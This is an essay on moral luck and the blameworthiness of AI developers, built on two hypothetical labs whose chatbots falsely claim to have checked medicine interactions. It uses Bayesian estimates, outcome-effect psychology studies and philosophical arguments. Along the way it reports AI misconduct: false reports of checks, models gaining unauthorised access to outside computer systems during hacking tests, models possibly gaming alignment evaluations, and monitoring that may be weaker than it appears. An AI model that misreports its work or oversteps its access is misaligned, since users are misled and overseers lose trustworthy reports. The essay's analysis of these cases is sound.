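John Stuart Mill was a utilitarian like Bentham, but he emphasised that falsehood damages trust beyond its individual victims. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, a chapter of his *Utilitarianism* (1863), he wrote that "any, even unintentional, deviation from truth" makes human assertion less trustworthy. He thought civilisation and happiness depended on this trustworthiness more than on almost anything else. The argument extends easily to chatbots, whose answers people now use much as they use each other's.

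Mill's account covers negligence whether or not the labs invited users to rely on them. It also covers failed deceptions, because a false report that fools nobody still makes such reports a less reliable guide to whether a check took place. All 25,000 of each lab's false reports therefore count. Most of Lab B's deceived users never learn the truth and go on trusting its model, even though its reports are less reliable than they think.

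The two labs have damaged trust about equally, even though Lab A's injury will probably reach the news and make people trust chatbots less. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) lists both overreliance and the erosion of trust among the risks of chatbots that seem human, and a loss of trust can correct overreliance. If people had too much faith in reports of checks, the news about Lab A will make them more cautious, as they should also have been with Lab B. Some will overreact and ignore good advice. The injury does cause that further damage, but those people may well become just as wary of Lab B's model.

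Relying on trust alone is a problem because it treats the public as the main victim, when a woman whose chatbot misleads her about her medicines has a complaint that her neighbours don't share.

### Weighing one injury against 20,000 deceptions

A judge who accepts that deception wrongs people even when it doesn't injure them still has to decide how serious that wrong is. Suppose the judge gives each of the 20,000 deceptions at each lab a weight of 1, and the injury at Lab A an additional weight of 1,000. Lab A's total is then 21,000 and Lab B's is 20,000, so the outcome at Lab A was 5% worse. If the injury weighs as much as 20,000 deceptions, the outcome at Lab A was twice as bad. There is no agreed scale for these weights, but even a small weight for each deception adds up over 20,000 deceptions.

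Some philosophers refuse to add up small complaints in this way. They would compare only the strongest complaint against each lab, that of the patient in intensive care with that of one person who took harmless tablets because of a false assurance. The gap between the labs is then wide again, even though both people had a right to know that nobody had checked.

Judging the labs by deceptions instead of injuries still leaves room for luck, because whether a false report deceives anyone depends on who reads it, which the lab doesn't control. A judge who disregards the injury because it happened by chance should, for the same reason, disregard whether users believed the reports. The judge can then consider only the labs' carelessness and the risk it created, which were the same at both labs.

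## What an injury shows about a developer's care, and how it misleads

Lab A and Lab B took equal care by stipulation, but a regulator comparing two real companies can't assume that they did. She may know little about how either trained its model, and her only firm fact may be that a user of one company's chatbot is in intensive care. She can reasonably suspect that company more than the other. Some philosophers think this kind of suspicion explains why results seem to matter to blame at all.

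### The injury as evidence of fault

Andrew Latus, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral luck, surveys this argument and finds versions of it in Norvin Richards, Brian Rosebury and Judith Jarvis Thomson. Nobody can directly observe how careless a driver is, so people judge by what they can see, such as an accident. Hitting a child exposes one driver's carelessness, while another driver with the same bad brakes gets home without anyone noticing his. On this view, luck affects what other people find out about the two drivers, but not what either deserves.

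Philosophers call the argument epistemic because it concerns what people know. It is consistent with the control principle and still makes sense of the habit of blaming the unlucky driver more. But it justifies only as much extra suspicion as the evidence warrants, and none once the observer knows how careful each driver was.

Suppose a careful lab causes an average of 0.2 serious injuries a year and a careless lab causes an average of 1. Before looking at a lab's record, the regulator thinks it equally likely to be either kind. Among 1,000 such labs, half of each kind, the Poisson formula predicts that about 91 careful labs and 316 careless ones will have at least one injury during the year. About 78% of these 407 labs are careless. If the regulator knows nothing else about a lab, an injury should therefore raise her probability that it was careless from 0.5 to 0.78.

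The other 593 labs have no injuries, and 184 of them are careless, so a clean record lowers the probability that a lab is careless only to 0.31. A careless lab has better than a one in three chance of a clean year like Lab B's.

A lab with exactly one injury is careless with probability 0.69, and this rises to 0.92 with two injuries. The 0.69 is a little below the 0.78 for labs with at least one injury because that group includes labs with several. These probabilities depend on how common careless labs are. If only one lab in ten were careless, a lab with at least one injury would still probably be careful, since its probability of being careless would be only 0.28.

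The regulator now compares two labs with unrelated practices, one with an injury and one without. If each lab was equally likely beforehand to be careful or careless, there is a 0.54 chance that the lab with the injury was more careless, a 0.39 chance that both took the same care, and a 0.07 chance that the lab without an injury was more careless. So the regulator has good reason to start her inquiries at the lab with the injury, but if she declared it the worse lab on that basis alone, she would be wrong nearly half the time.

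These figures all apply only if she doesn't know how the labs worked. If she has read the training records and established that each lab had an expected harm of 1, she learns nothing more about their care from the injury, just as she would learn nothing about a die by rolling a six if she already knew it was fair. The epistemic argument therefore gives no reason to blame Lab A more than Lab B once a judge accepts that they were equally careless.

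### Counting deceptions instead of injuries

The regulator can get much better evidence by sampling the model's conversations. At the rate assumed for Lab A, one serious deception in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of a million would contain about 100. A careful lab with a fifth of that rate would have about 20. Chance typically moves the larger count by about 10 and the smaller by 4 or 5. An auditor who classed every lab with more than 50 deceptions as careless would therefore misclassify fewer than one lab in 10 million of either kind.

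Even a sample of 100,000 would distinguish careless labs from careful ones fairly well. It would contain about 10 deceptions for a careless lab and 2 for a careful one. An auditor who judged a lab careless if its sample contained 6 or more would misjudge about one careless lab in 15 and one careful lab in 60. Injuries are much worse evidence because only one serious deception in 20,000 leads to an injury.

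The auditor needs access to the logs to count deceptions of this kind. If the model reports that it checked two medicines but the log contains no lookup, the report is false whether or not the user came to harm.

Chance in training can still affect the rate of deception. If commercial models vary about as much as Jose and Stastny's repeated runs did, an unlucky run could easily explain why one lab's model deceives a third more often than another's, but it would be a poor excuse for a fivefold difference.

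### Injuries that nobody records

A regulator hears about an injury only if somebody connects it with the model and then complains, sues or talks to a reporter. A man who collapses after taking two medicines may never mention that he asked a chatbot about them, and his doctors may attribute the collapse to his age.

Suppose people trace only one injury in ten to the model. A lab with no recorded injuries is then careless with probability 0.48, so its clean record is almost no evidence of care. Recorded injuries can even be evidence of care if labs differ in how hard they look. Suppose the careful lab follows up every complaint and finds all its injuries, while only a tenth of the careless lab's are discovered. The careful lab now has more recorded injuries on average, 0.2 against 0.1, and a recorded injury lowers the probability of carelessness from 0.5 to 0.34.

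Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a detailed account of one such search. It describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some of the relevant transcripts, and staff discovered the fourth incident only in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic would have reported only three incidents if it had stopped after the first scan, and might have reported none if it had never searched.

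People can also agree that an incident happened but disagree about what it is evidence of. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back. A badly configured test may itself be a lapse in care, though a different one from training a model badly.

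In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had had no incident as severe, but Benton thought that was "partly a matter of luck". He gave no figures, so this is an informed opinion and not a measurement, but it is right to ask how much of a clean record is due to luck.

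### Low risk without much care

A developer may also cause little harm because its model can't do much. If Lab B had trained its model just as carelessly but offered it only for recommending films, the model's false reports would probably not have put anyone in hospital. Injuries are therefore a fair guide to which labs took more care only when the labs' models have similar abilities and uses.

METR drew a related distinction in October 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. The report had argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, partly because the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic,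 Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

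The same reasoning applies to catastrophic misalignment, though it is very different from a false assurance about two medicines. If a developer's good record is mostly due to its models' weak capabilities, the record is little evidence of its care. The next model may be able to do more damage, and the expected harm would then rise even if the developer were just as careful as before. Anyone who wants to credit a lab for low risk should ask what keeps the risk low.

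### How people judge one case and how they judge two

If people blame the unlucky driver more only because they treat the accident as evidence, the extra blame should mostly vanish when they can see that both drivers behaved identically. Psychologists have tested a similar prediction in studies of the outcome effect, the tendency to judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends badly.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), used a story about a mother who is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stay by the tub, believes that he will, and is gone for five minutes. In one version the mother, Anna, comes back to find him drowned, and in the other, Beth finds her son standing where she left him. Some participants read one version and others read both. They then repeated the experiment with John and Frank, two toymakers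 who buy paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead. Each believes the problem is over and doesn't have the paint tested. John's paint contains lead and three children die, while Frank's is harmless.

The table gives the size of the outcome effect among people who read only one version, measured by Cohen's *d*. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Researchers usually treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large. The last column covers people who read both versions and gives the share who rated the two agents identically.

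| Story and judgement | Outcome effect, one version read (*d*) | Same rating, both versions read |
|---|---|---|
| Bath: wrongness | 0.44 | 89% |
| Bath: blameworthiness | 0.39 | 87% |
| Bath: deserved punishment | 0.79 | 64% |
| Toymaker: wrongness | 0.36 | 89% |
| Toymaker: blameworthiness | 0.33 | 83% |
| Toymaker: deserved punishment | 1.07 | 55% |

For the bath story, 196 people read one version and 95 read both; for the toymaker story, the numbers were 254 and 320. People who read only one version blamed the unlucky agent more. More than four in five of those who read both found the two agents equally blameworthy. Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle hardly arises, because so few people share the intuition behind it.

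Asking about two people side by side might push participants to look consistent. That probably explains some of the agreement, but it can't easily explain why the same people were much more willing to give Anna and Beth different punishments, since a wish to seem consistent should have affected both answers. The pattern also held when the researchers asked 140 people to judge a single toymaker under two different endings.

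The wording of the question may matter too. Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" each agent was. They mention unpublished findings suggesting that the outcome affects people's answers more when the question uses the word "blame" instead. That would fit the difference between the blame an agent deserves and the blame it receives.

None of the experiments described here involved an AI developer. The toymaker comes closest, because he sells a product to strangers after skipping a test that would have revealed the danger. But John's paint differs from Frank's before any child touches a toy, so John is more like a lab that never found out its training run had gone badly than like Lab A. John is also one craftsman, and people may judge a large company differently.

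### Stated principles

Kneer and Machery report that when Lench and colleagues (2015) asked people directly in two studies, 85% and 63% rejected the idea that luck alone should make a moral difference. Yet people who read about only one accident regularly judge it more harshly if it caused harm. Many would presumably disown that judgement if someone pointed out that it depended on luck.

Lench and colleagues' questionnaire mixed at least four kinds of moral judgement, which makes its percentages hard to interpret. Kneer and Machery asked about each kind separately. They described two people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind, one of whom causes a very bad outcome purely by chance. Among the 320 people who had just judged both toymakers, 83% agreed that the two were equally blameworthy and 64% that they deserved equal punishment. Comparing the toymakers first could have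 influenced those answers, so the researchers asked 121 new people who had read no story. About three quarters still agreed on blame, and just over half on punishment.

Most people thus seem to depart from their principles mainly when they see one case at a time. Unfortunately, regulators, jurors and newspaper readers usually see injuries that way.

### Why the unlucky agent looks more negligent

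Kneer and Machery gave 566 people one version of the bath story and asked about Anna's or Beth's state of mind, to find out what produces the outcome effect. Participants didn't think Anna had known or believed more about the danger than Beth had. But they put the average probability of an accident at 59% for Anna and 47% for Beth, and they agreed more strongly that Anna should have been aware of it. The outcome made the accident seem more likely, which made the mother seem more negligent. In the toymaker case, the outcome had no significant effect on blame once the researchers controlled for these two judgements, though part of its effect on punishment remained.

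Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it had been more likely all along. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), studied it in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one, 169 people read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides that it won't flood this year and spends the money for flood protection on the workers' kitchens. In one version nothing happens, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. People who read about the deaths rated the flood as more likely and Ms Russel as more negligent, blamed her more, and thought she deserved more punishment. Judgements of risk and negligence again accounted for most of the effect on blame, but only about a third of the effect on punishment.

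The gap between blame and punishment was even wider in experiments about a driver. Nobes and Martin, in *They Should Have Known Better* (2022), told 343 people about Cynthia, whose little brother asks her to drive through a large pile of leaves. Under the leaves are either sticks or two hiding children, whom she kills. Participants read that Cynthia had been careful, negligent or reckless, or read nothing about how careful she had been. On a scale from 0 to 10, the deaths raised the punishment people thought she deserved by an average of 5.35 points, but raised blame by only 0.94. Blame rose mostly because people saw her as more negligent.

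When Cynthia was negligent or reckless and killed the children, 71 of 89 participants chose a sentence of at least a few weeks in jail, compared with 4 of 84 when she was just as careless but hit only sticks. A second study with 341 participants gave similar results.

Nobes and Martin also found that people who knew nothing about Cynthia's driving blamed her about as much as those who had read that she was negligent. If people treat companies the same way, a developer that keeps its testing secret should expect the public to assume negligence once someone gets hurt.

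Outcomes have a modest effect on blame, and it doesn't always appear. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) draws on an older experiment in which a man fires at a shadow in his daughter's bedroom and kills either a burglar or a family friend. Participants' blame averaged 3.6 out of 10 when he killed the burglar and 5.8 when he killed the friend. When Nobes and colleagues ran a version of the story with 300 people, the victim's identity made only a slight difference to blame, while ratings of the man's negligence made a large one. They also cite Jennifer Robbennolt's review of earlier research, which found an average correlation of just 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame.

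### Whether the effect is a mistake

The outcome effect could be an error, or it could be the sensible inference that the epistemic argument describes, since an accident is some evidence that an accident was likely. If a person has no idea how often toddlers climb into baths and treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then by the standard calculation her estimate should move to 67% after one drowning and to 33% after one uneventful phone call. The two groups in the bath experiment were only 12 points apart. Adults know something about toddlers, so their estimates should shift less than hers, but the size of the gap doesn't prove that they reasoned badly.

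Kneer and Machery think they did. Negligence depends on how likely harm was when the person acted, given what a reasonable person would have known, and Anna couldn't have known the outcome when she went to answer the phone. Even if a drowning is evidence that the danger was greater than it seemed, it doesn't follow that she should have realised this. Suppose Lab A's user was injured by an interaction between the two medicines that no pharmacologist had described. The injury would show that the answer was riskier than anyone thought, but not that the lab had overlooked anything.

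The effect is much stronger when people see one case than when they compare two. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that it must therefore be a bias, but a perfectly rational person would show the same pattern, since someone who sees both mothers do the same thing knows that the drowning is equally good evidence about the risk each of them took. The farm story gives stronger evidence of bias. Its text describes the downpour as one "that nobody saw coming", which makes it poor evidence that Ms Russel should have prepared for it, yet participants still rated her as more negligent after it.

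The disagreement is still open. The philosopher Brian Hedden titled a 2019 article *Hindsight bias is not a bias*, and Nobes and colleagues discuss rational updating as an alternative explanation of their own results.

The psychologist Mark Alicke offers a less flattering explanation, that people blame first and look for reasons afterwards. They react to the dead child, then decide that the mother must have been negligent. This would produce the same statistical link between negligence and blame. In the bath experiment, participants rated wrongness or punishment before they answered the questions about negligence, so they could have used those answers to justify their ratings. Kneer and Skoczeń asked about risk and negligence first and found much the same link. This is some evidence against Alicke's explanation but doesn't refute it, because a reader can form a judgement of blame before answering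 any question.

With better information about what the developer did, a rational judge won't need to infer the developer's care from the injury, and a biased judge will be less likely to err. A judge can therefore look for that information without first settling whether their use of the injury is rational or biased.

### Procedures for judging a developer

Comparison is the best-supported way to reduce the effect of outcomes on judgements of blame. The judge should compare Lab A's conduct with that of a developer that did similar things without injuring anyone, and ask what Lab A did worse. If no such developer is available, the judge can imagine Lab A's own year with a different ending and judge both versions. Merely thinking about other possible outcomes is less effective, and Kneer and Skoczeń found that it reduced the outcome effect somewhat but didn't remove it.

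They got a similar result when people estimated the risk before learning the outcome. Making the estimate first is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and leaves a written figure that others can hold the judge to. For an AI developer, the estimate should cover how often the model deceives people, how many of them are likely to act on the deception, and how many injuries to expect.

The most effective of their three remedies was to have an expert tell people how likely the harm had been beforehand. Courts sometimes do this, though the researchers think too rarely. In the case of the two labs, an expert could describe the same risk in two ways. A risk of one serious injury in 200 million conversations sounds like something no reasonable developer would worry about, but an expected harm of one serious injury from the model's use sounds much more worrying. The expert should give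 both figures and work from data that existed before the injury, since knowing the outcome may affect experts too. Kneer and Machery cite evidence of outcome effects among professional judges.

Some risks have no trustworthy measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. In its risk report, Anthropic lists the related limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. It is easier to measure how often models falsely report having done checks, provided the auditor samples real conversations.

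A more radical precaution is to keep the outcome away from whoever judges the developer's care. One file would contain the training decisions, test results, staff warnings and reasons for release, and a second would describe the injury. An official who had seen only the first file would write down how careful the developer was before anyone opened the second. Kneer and Skoczeń did not include this among the three remedies they tested, so the case for it rests on common sense. One difficulty is that an official who receives a file will guess that somebody got hurt. The regulator could mix in files from developers whose models have caused no known injuries, which would also provide cases for comparison.

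An official who keeps the files apart should still treat the injury as evidence. After recording a view of the developer's care, the official can open the outcome file and adjust that view by the right amount. Suppose the conduct file left a 5% probability that the developer was careless. With the expected harms used earlier, learning of at least one injury should raise this to about 16%. That may justify another look at the test results, in case the developer left something out, but it does not justify a finding of negligence.

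## The case that results do not change blame

Suppose the official has read both files, found nothing hidden, and concluded that Lab A and Lab B were equally careless. The injury is then no longer a reason to suspect Lab A of worse conduct. Philosophers who reject resultant moral luck think that, in this case, the injury has no bearing on how blameworthy Lab A is. They argue for this in different ways, so an objection to one argument may not affect the others.

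### Being to blame for more things

Michael Zimmerman's argument starts from control. Applied to the labs, it goes like this:

1. How blameworthy an agent is depends on what the agent freely did.
2. Lab A freely trained, tested and released its model, and the injury was a further consequence that it did not directly control.
3. Lab B freely did the same things.
4. So the two labs are equally blameworthy.

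Zimmerman writes that there is "no fresh injection of freedom" between an act and its consequences. He infers that the consequences add no responsibility.

Zimmerman still accepts that Lab A is to blame for the injury, and that Lab B is to blame for nothing like it. But he distinguishes the scope of responsibility, which is what an agent is responsible for, from its degree, which is how blameworthy the agent is. He therefore accepts that Lab A is "more to blame" in the sense that it is to blame for more things, but not in the sense that it deserves more blame.

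An agent can be to blame for more things without being more to blame. Lab A is to blame for the injury only because it was careless, so a judge who has already blamed it for the carelessness seems to count the same fault twice by blaming it again for the injury.

Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, argues that Zimmerman leaves out the wrongfulness of the act. On Tiffany's account, the blame an agent deserves is that wrongfulness multiplied by the agent's responsibility for the act, which runs from 0 to 1. He imagines three assassins with equal control over what they do. Villanelle shoots Eve dead, Oxana fires an identical shot that hits a falling chandelier, and Irina wants only to wound Eve. Zimmerman would agree that Irina deserves less blame than the other two. Since all three have equal control, her act must be less wrong.

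Zimmerman's argument therefore shows that the labs are equally responsible, but not that they did equal wrong. Suppose blameworthiness is responsibility multiplied by wrongfulness, and each lab's responsibility is 0.8. If training a model carelessly has a wrongfulness of 10, and injuring someone through careless training has a wrongfulness of 15, then Lab A's blameworthiness is 12 and Lab B's is 8. Tiffany doesn't think anyone can measure blame this precisely, but the formula shows how equally responsible labs could differ in blameworthiness.

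Zimmerman's defenders can reply that the wrongfulness that matters to blame depends only on the quality of the agent's will, meaning the regard for other people that the act reveals. Irina's plan reveals less contempt for Eve's life than Oxana's plan does, but the chandelier reveals nothing about Oxana. Both labs cared too little, and equally little, about whether their users got hurt, so on this view both acts have a wrongfulness of 10.

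Tiffany grants that this is intuitive but thinks it undermines the idea of scope. If only the will matters, it is unclear why the injury belongs among the things Lab A is to blame for. Peter Graham accepts this consequence and holds that people are fundamentally blameworthy only for their attitudes and intentions, not for their actions. Tiffany has no argument against Graham's view but considers it a drastic revision of ordinary practice.

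A milder revision is possible. "Lab A is to blame for the injury" can mean that Lab A's blameworthy conduct led to the injury, which the victim has good reason to want to know, without implying that the injury is part of what makes Lab A blameworthy. The injury then adds to the scope of Lab A's blame, meaning what it is to blame for, without changing the degree. But this depends on the claim about quality of will, which Zimmerman's point about control doesn't establish.

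### Labs that never got the chance

Zimmerman applies his view to luck in circumstances and character as well. Imagine a Lab C whose founders would have trained and released a model just as carelessly, but whose main investor pulled out before they could start. The founders had no more control over the investor's decision than Lab B had over its users' prescriptions. On Zimmerman's view, Lab C is blameworthy to the same degree as the other two labs, even though the scope of its responsibility is zero because there is nothing it is to blame for.

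The same goes for founders who stayed out of the market only because they were too timid to enter it. Zimmerman's example is a man who doesn't shoot another man because he is timid or thick-skinned, or because he is deaf and can't hear the other man's insults. If he would otherwise have freely fired, he is as responsible as a man who did. Zimmerman makes an exception only for traits so essential that the man would not be himself without them.

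A judge who accepted all this could hardly finish comparing any two companies. The judge would also have to blame Lab A and Lab B for whatever they would have done if they were close to bankruptcy or working for a dictator, and the two might well differ in those situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that many claims about what people would have done are neither true nor false. It also describes Nathan Hanna's example of Jenny, who grew up in an isolated utopia and never developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny. She would have collaborated with a regime like Nazi Germany's if she had lived under one, but Hanna finds her less culpable than someone who really did collaborate.

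Philosophers who reject this extension can still reject resultant moral luck. Andrew Khoury, whom Tiffany discusses, argues that circumstances affect blame by affecting what an agent wills, while results do not affect the agent's will. On this view, Lab C has less to answer for because it never made the careless decisions that Labs A and B made. The injury in Lab A's case does not add to Lab A's blame, because it did not change what Lab A had decided.

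Tiffany tests this with a fourth assassin, Dasha, who is determined to kill Eve and has begun to track Eve's daily routine when the police arrest Dasha on unrelated charges. Her will seems as bad as Oxana's, but she seems less blameworthy, because Oxana fired. If so, blame depends on more than quality of will. Like Robert Hartman, Tiffany then argues that anyone who accepts that luck in circumstances can affect blame should accept that luck in results can too.

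But Dasha and Oxana still differ in what they did. Dasha could have changed her mind before she reached for a gun, whereas Oxana had already pulled the trigger. Lab A and Lab B both released their models. A judge can be more lenient towards a developer who stopped, or had to stop, before release without favouring one of two developers who both went ahead.

### Playing a hand badly

Enoch (2019), in *Playing the Hand You're Dealt*, compares moral judgement with judgements of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a basketball coach who has to decide, in the last seconds of a tied game, which player should take the final shot. Suppose one player scores from that position 45% of the time and the other 30%, and nothing else distinguishes them. Choosing the first is the right decision even if she misses. For the labs, the argument is:

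1. Whether a choice is rational depends on the options and probabilities when the agent makes it, not on how it turns out.
2. Moral judgement of a choice works in the same way.
3. The two labs faced the same options and probabilities, and chose alike.
4. So the injury makes no difference to the moral judgement that Lab A's choice deserves.

The labs are like two coaches who both picked the weaker player because they hadn't looked at the statistics, though only one of them lost. The comparison doesn't lead to Zimmerman's conclusion about Lab C, because blame depends on how well an agent chose in its circumstances. A coach with no good shooters can still choose well among the players available, and Lab A should likewise be judged on how well it chose under the commercial pressure it faced.

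The example shows at least that people can evaluate a choice without considering its result. Enoch argues that they also have reason to evaluate choices morally in this way, because how well someone played a hand predicts their future behaviour better than whether they won. If the labs keep the same practices and the same number of users, each can expect one serious injury over its next 200 million conversations, whatever happened in the last 200 million.

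But prediction is a weak basis for blame. Lab A might be so shaken by the injury that it starts testing properly, while Lab B carries on as before. Lab B would then be more dangerous, but that wouldn't mean Lab A deserved less blame for its earlier carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that other theories of what blame is for, such as Mitchell Berman's, give results a role. It suggests that Enoch's comparison is strong enough without the appeal to prediction, and that anyone who treats moral judgement differently from rational judgement should explain why.

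One explanation is that blame concerns what people do to each other. A coach who picks the wrong player has made a mistake, but she hasn't seriously injured anyone. Lab A's user can complain about more than a poor decision, because the decision physically harmed her.

Enoch's defender can answer that her complaint gives her a claim against Lab A that nobody has against Lab B, perhaps for treatment or an apology, but doesn't make Lab A's decision any worse. If she asked what Lab A should have done differently, the answer would be that it should have tested for false reports of checks, and so should Lab B. This is convincing as an account of how to judge decisions. But someone who thinks agents also deserve blame for what their decisions do to people could accept all of it and still blame Lab A more. Enoch puts the burden of argument on that person but does not prove that moral judgement must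 ignore results.

### Causes of a fall in a dark car park

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds Lab A's model into its app, which makes the chain the model's deployer. One evening the model tells a customer that it has checked and his local branch has his tablets. It hasn't checked, and the branch has none. He hurries there, trips in a car park where the lamp has been broken for weeks, and fractures his skull.

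On a counterfactual theory, a cause is roughly something without which the outcome would not have happened. The false report, the chain's decision to use the model without a warning, the man's hurry and the broken lamp are all causes in this sense. On a productive theory, a cause transfers energy to its effect, so the man's own movement and the hard ground caused the fracture, and the report contributed almost nothing. If a friend had also wrongly texted him that the tablets were in stock, and he would have gone because of that text alone, the report would have a smaller role on the counterfactual theory too.

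Matt Talbert built a 2024 argument against resultant moral luck on difficulties like these. In the case of the car park, it runs:

1. If causing an injury made Lab A more blameworthy, a judge would have to know whether, and perhaps how far, Lab A caused it.
2. In some cases, only a theory of causation can settle that.
3. A judge who knows how careless Lab A was, and why, can tell how blameworthy it is without a theory of causation.
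4. So causing the injury does not make Lab A more blameworthy.

An injury could affect Lab A's blame only if Lab A had some causal connection to it, so if that connection makes no difference to blame, neither does the injury.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Talbert drew on two cases from Sara Bernstein. In one, two assassins shoot a man when either bullet alone would have killed him. In the other, the victim is harder to kill and dies only because both bullets hit him. Bernstein suggests that responsibility grows with an agent's causal contribution. Each assassin might contribute more in the first case on a productive theory of causation, but more in the second on a counterfactual theory. Talbert thinks that switching from one theory to the other would give a person no reason to think better or worse of any of the assassins.

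The argument's weak point is that hard cases about causation don't show that causation is irrelevant in easy ones. Similarly, hard cases about consent don't show that consent makes no difference to whether a surgeon has wronged a patient. The comparison between the labs is easy in one respect, because no theory of causation could make Lab B a cause of an injury that never happened.

Talbert can reply that the two kinds of hard case feel different. When it is unclear whether a patient consented, it is also unclear how badly the surgeon behaved. In the car park, a judge can be completely unsure what caused the fracture but sure how badly Lab A behaved. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks blame rises and falls with an agent's share in causing the harm. It will not persuade everyone who thinks that being a clear cause of harm adds some blame, since they may have a different intuition.

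Talbert also argues that causation should be irrelevant because resentment is a response to disregard for other people. Nobody can learn how much disregard Lab A showed from the broken lamp or from a theory of energy transfer. But this argument repeats the claim about quality of will. Talbert's cases make that claim more attractive, though a critic who thinks people can also resent the harm itself will not accept it as a premise.

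### When the blame seems too small for the injury

After an injury like the one in the car park, people can feel that somebody must deserve more blame than anyone seems to. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines such a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories assign to people, individually or together, and the amount that people strongly intuit there should be. If the fractured skull seems to warrant 10 units of blame, but Lab A deserves 4 for its negligence and the deployer deserves 2 for its own, the gap is 4 units.

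Huzeyfe Demirtas rejects resultant moral luck and denies that moral responsibility is proportionate to causal responsibility. He has also argued that AI creates responsibility gaps, but that older technologies raised the same kind of concern and that the gaps are no reason against developing or using AI. The two positions fit together well. If the severity of an injury adds nothing to the blame anyone deserves, the missing 4 units reflect how terrible the injury was rather than how badly anyone behaved, so they are not blame that somebody has escaped.

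Lab A still deserves its 4 units of blame. A developer could misuse the idea of a gap by pointing to the lamp, the deployer and the customer to distract from its own carelessness. But if blame doesn't depend on causal shares, adding more causes cannot reduce it.

### Unfair blame

Blaming Lab A more than Lab B can also seem simply unfair. A quick version of this argument says:

1. It is unfair to blame one of two agents more because of something neither controlled.
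2. The labs differ only in something neither controlled.
3. So it is unfair to blame Lab A more.
4. So Lab A does not deserve more blame.

The last step assumes what it is meant to prove, that factors beyond an agent's control can't affect what the agent deserves. If the injury did make Lab A deserve more blame, blaming it more would be no less fair than giving a heavier sentence for a worse crime.

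Sand and Klenk (2021), in *Moral Luck and Unfair Blame*, make a more limited argument about how to treat people who are equally blameworthy. They accept the control principle for the sake of argument, so they assume equal blameworthiness and do not try to prove it. They think calling a judgement of blameworthiness unfair is a category mistake, since such a judgement is either fitting or not.

Enoch and Marmor propose a solution to the problem of moral luck in *The Case Against Moral Luck*. They separate blameworthiness, which they think luck can't affect, from reactions such as punishment, condemnation and remorse, which may depend on other things. A regulator could then judge the labs equally blameworthy but condemn only Lab A, perhaps because a public example would deter others. Sand and Klenk reply that this solves the problem but is unfair to Lab A, because it treats equally blameworthy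 agents differently over something they didn't control.

Hanna objects that bad luck isn't unfair, since nobody is treated unfairly just because someone else happens to walk past a drowning child and gets the chance to be a hero. Sand and Klenk agree that luck itself is neither fair nor unfair, but argue that people's responses to it can be. They imagine two sisters who train equally hard for a race, and one loses because her shoelace comes undone. Her loss is only bad luck, but it would be unfair of their parents to reward only the winner. On their view, a regulator's choice of whom to condemn can likewise be unfair, even though it was only chance that Lab A's user had the dangerous prescription.

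Sand and Klenk treat the unfairness of unequal blame as one reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. Blaming takes resources, so a regulator with enough for only one investigation may have to leave Lab B alone. Repentance can also justify a difference, and Lab A might earn gentler treatment by admitting its fault while Lab B denies everything. The injured user's relationship to Lab A may entitle them to reproach it in ways that a stranger could not.

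Sand and Klenk say that equally blameworthy agents should receive equal blame only if the blame one has already received was proportionate. If newspapers have blamed Lab A too harshly, fairness doesn't require them to blame Lab B as harshly. But anyone applying this rule has to know how much blame would have been proportionate.

### How much blame both labs deserve

None of these arguments establishes how much blame the two labs deserve. Suppose people who hear only about Lab A rate its blameworthiness 8 out of 10, and people who hear only about Lab B rate its blameworthiness 5. A judge could make the scores equal by raising Lab B's to 8, lowering Lab A's to 5, or giving both some other score, including zero.

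Neither original score is a safe starting point, since the outcome effect may have made the 8 too high and the 5 too low. A compromise of 6.5 would only average two reactions that luck affected in both cases.

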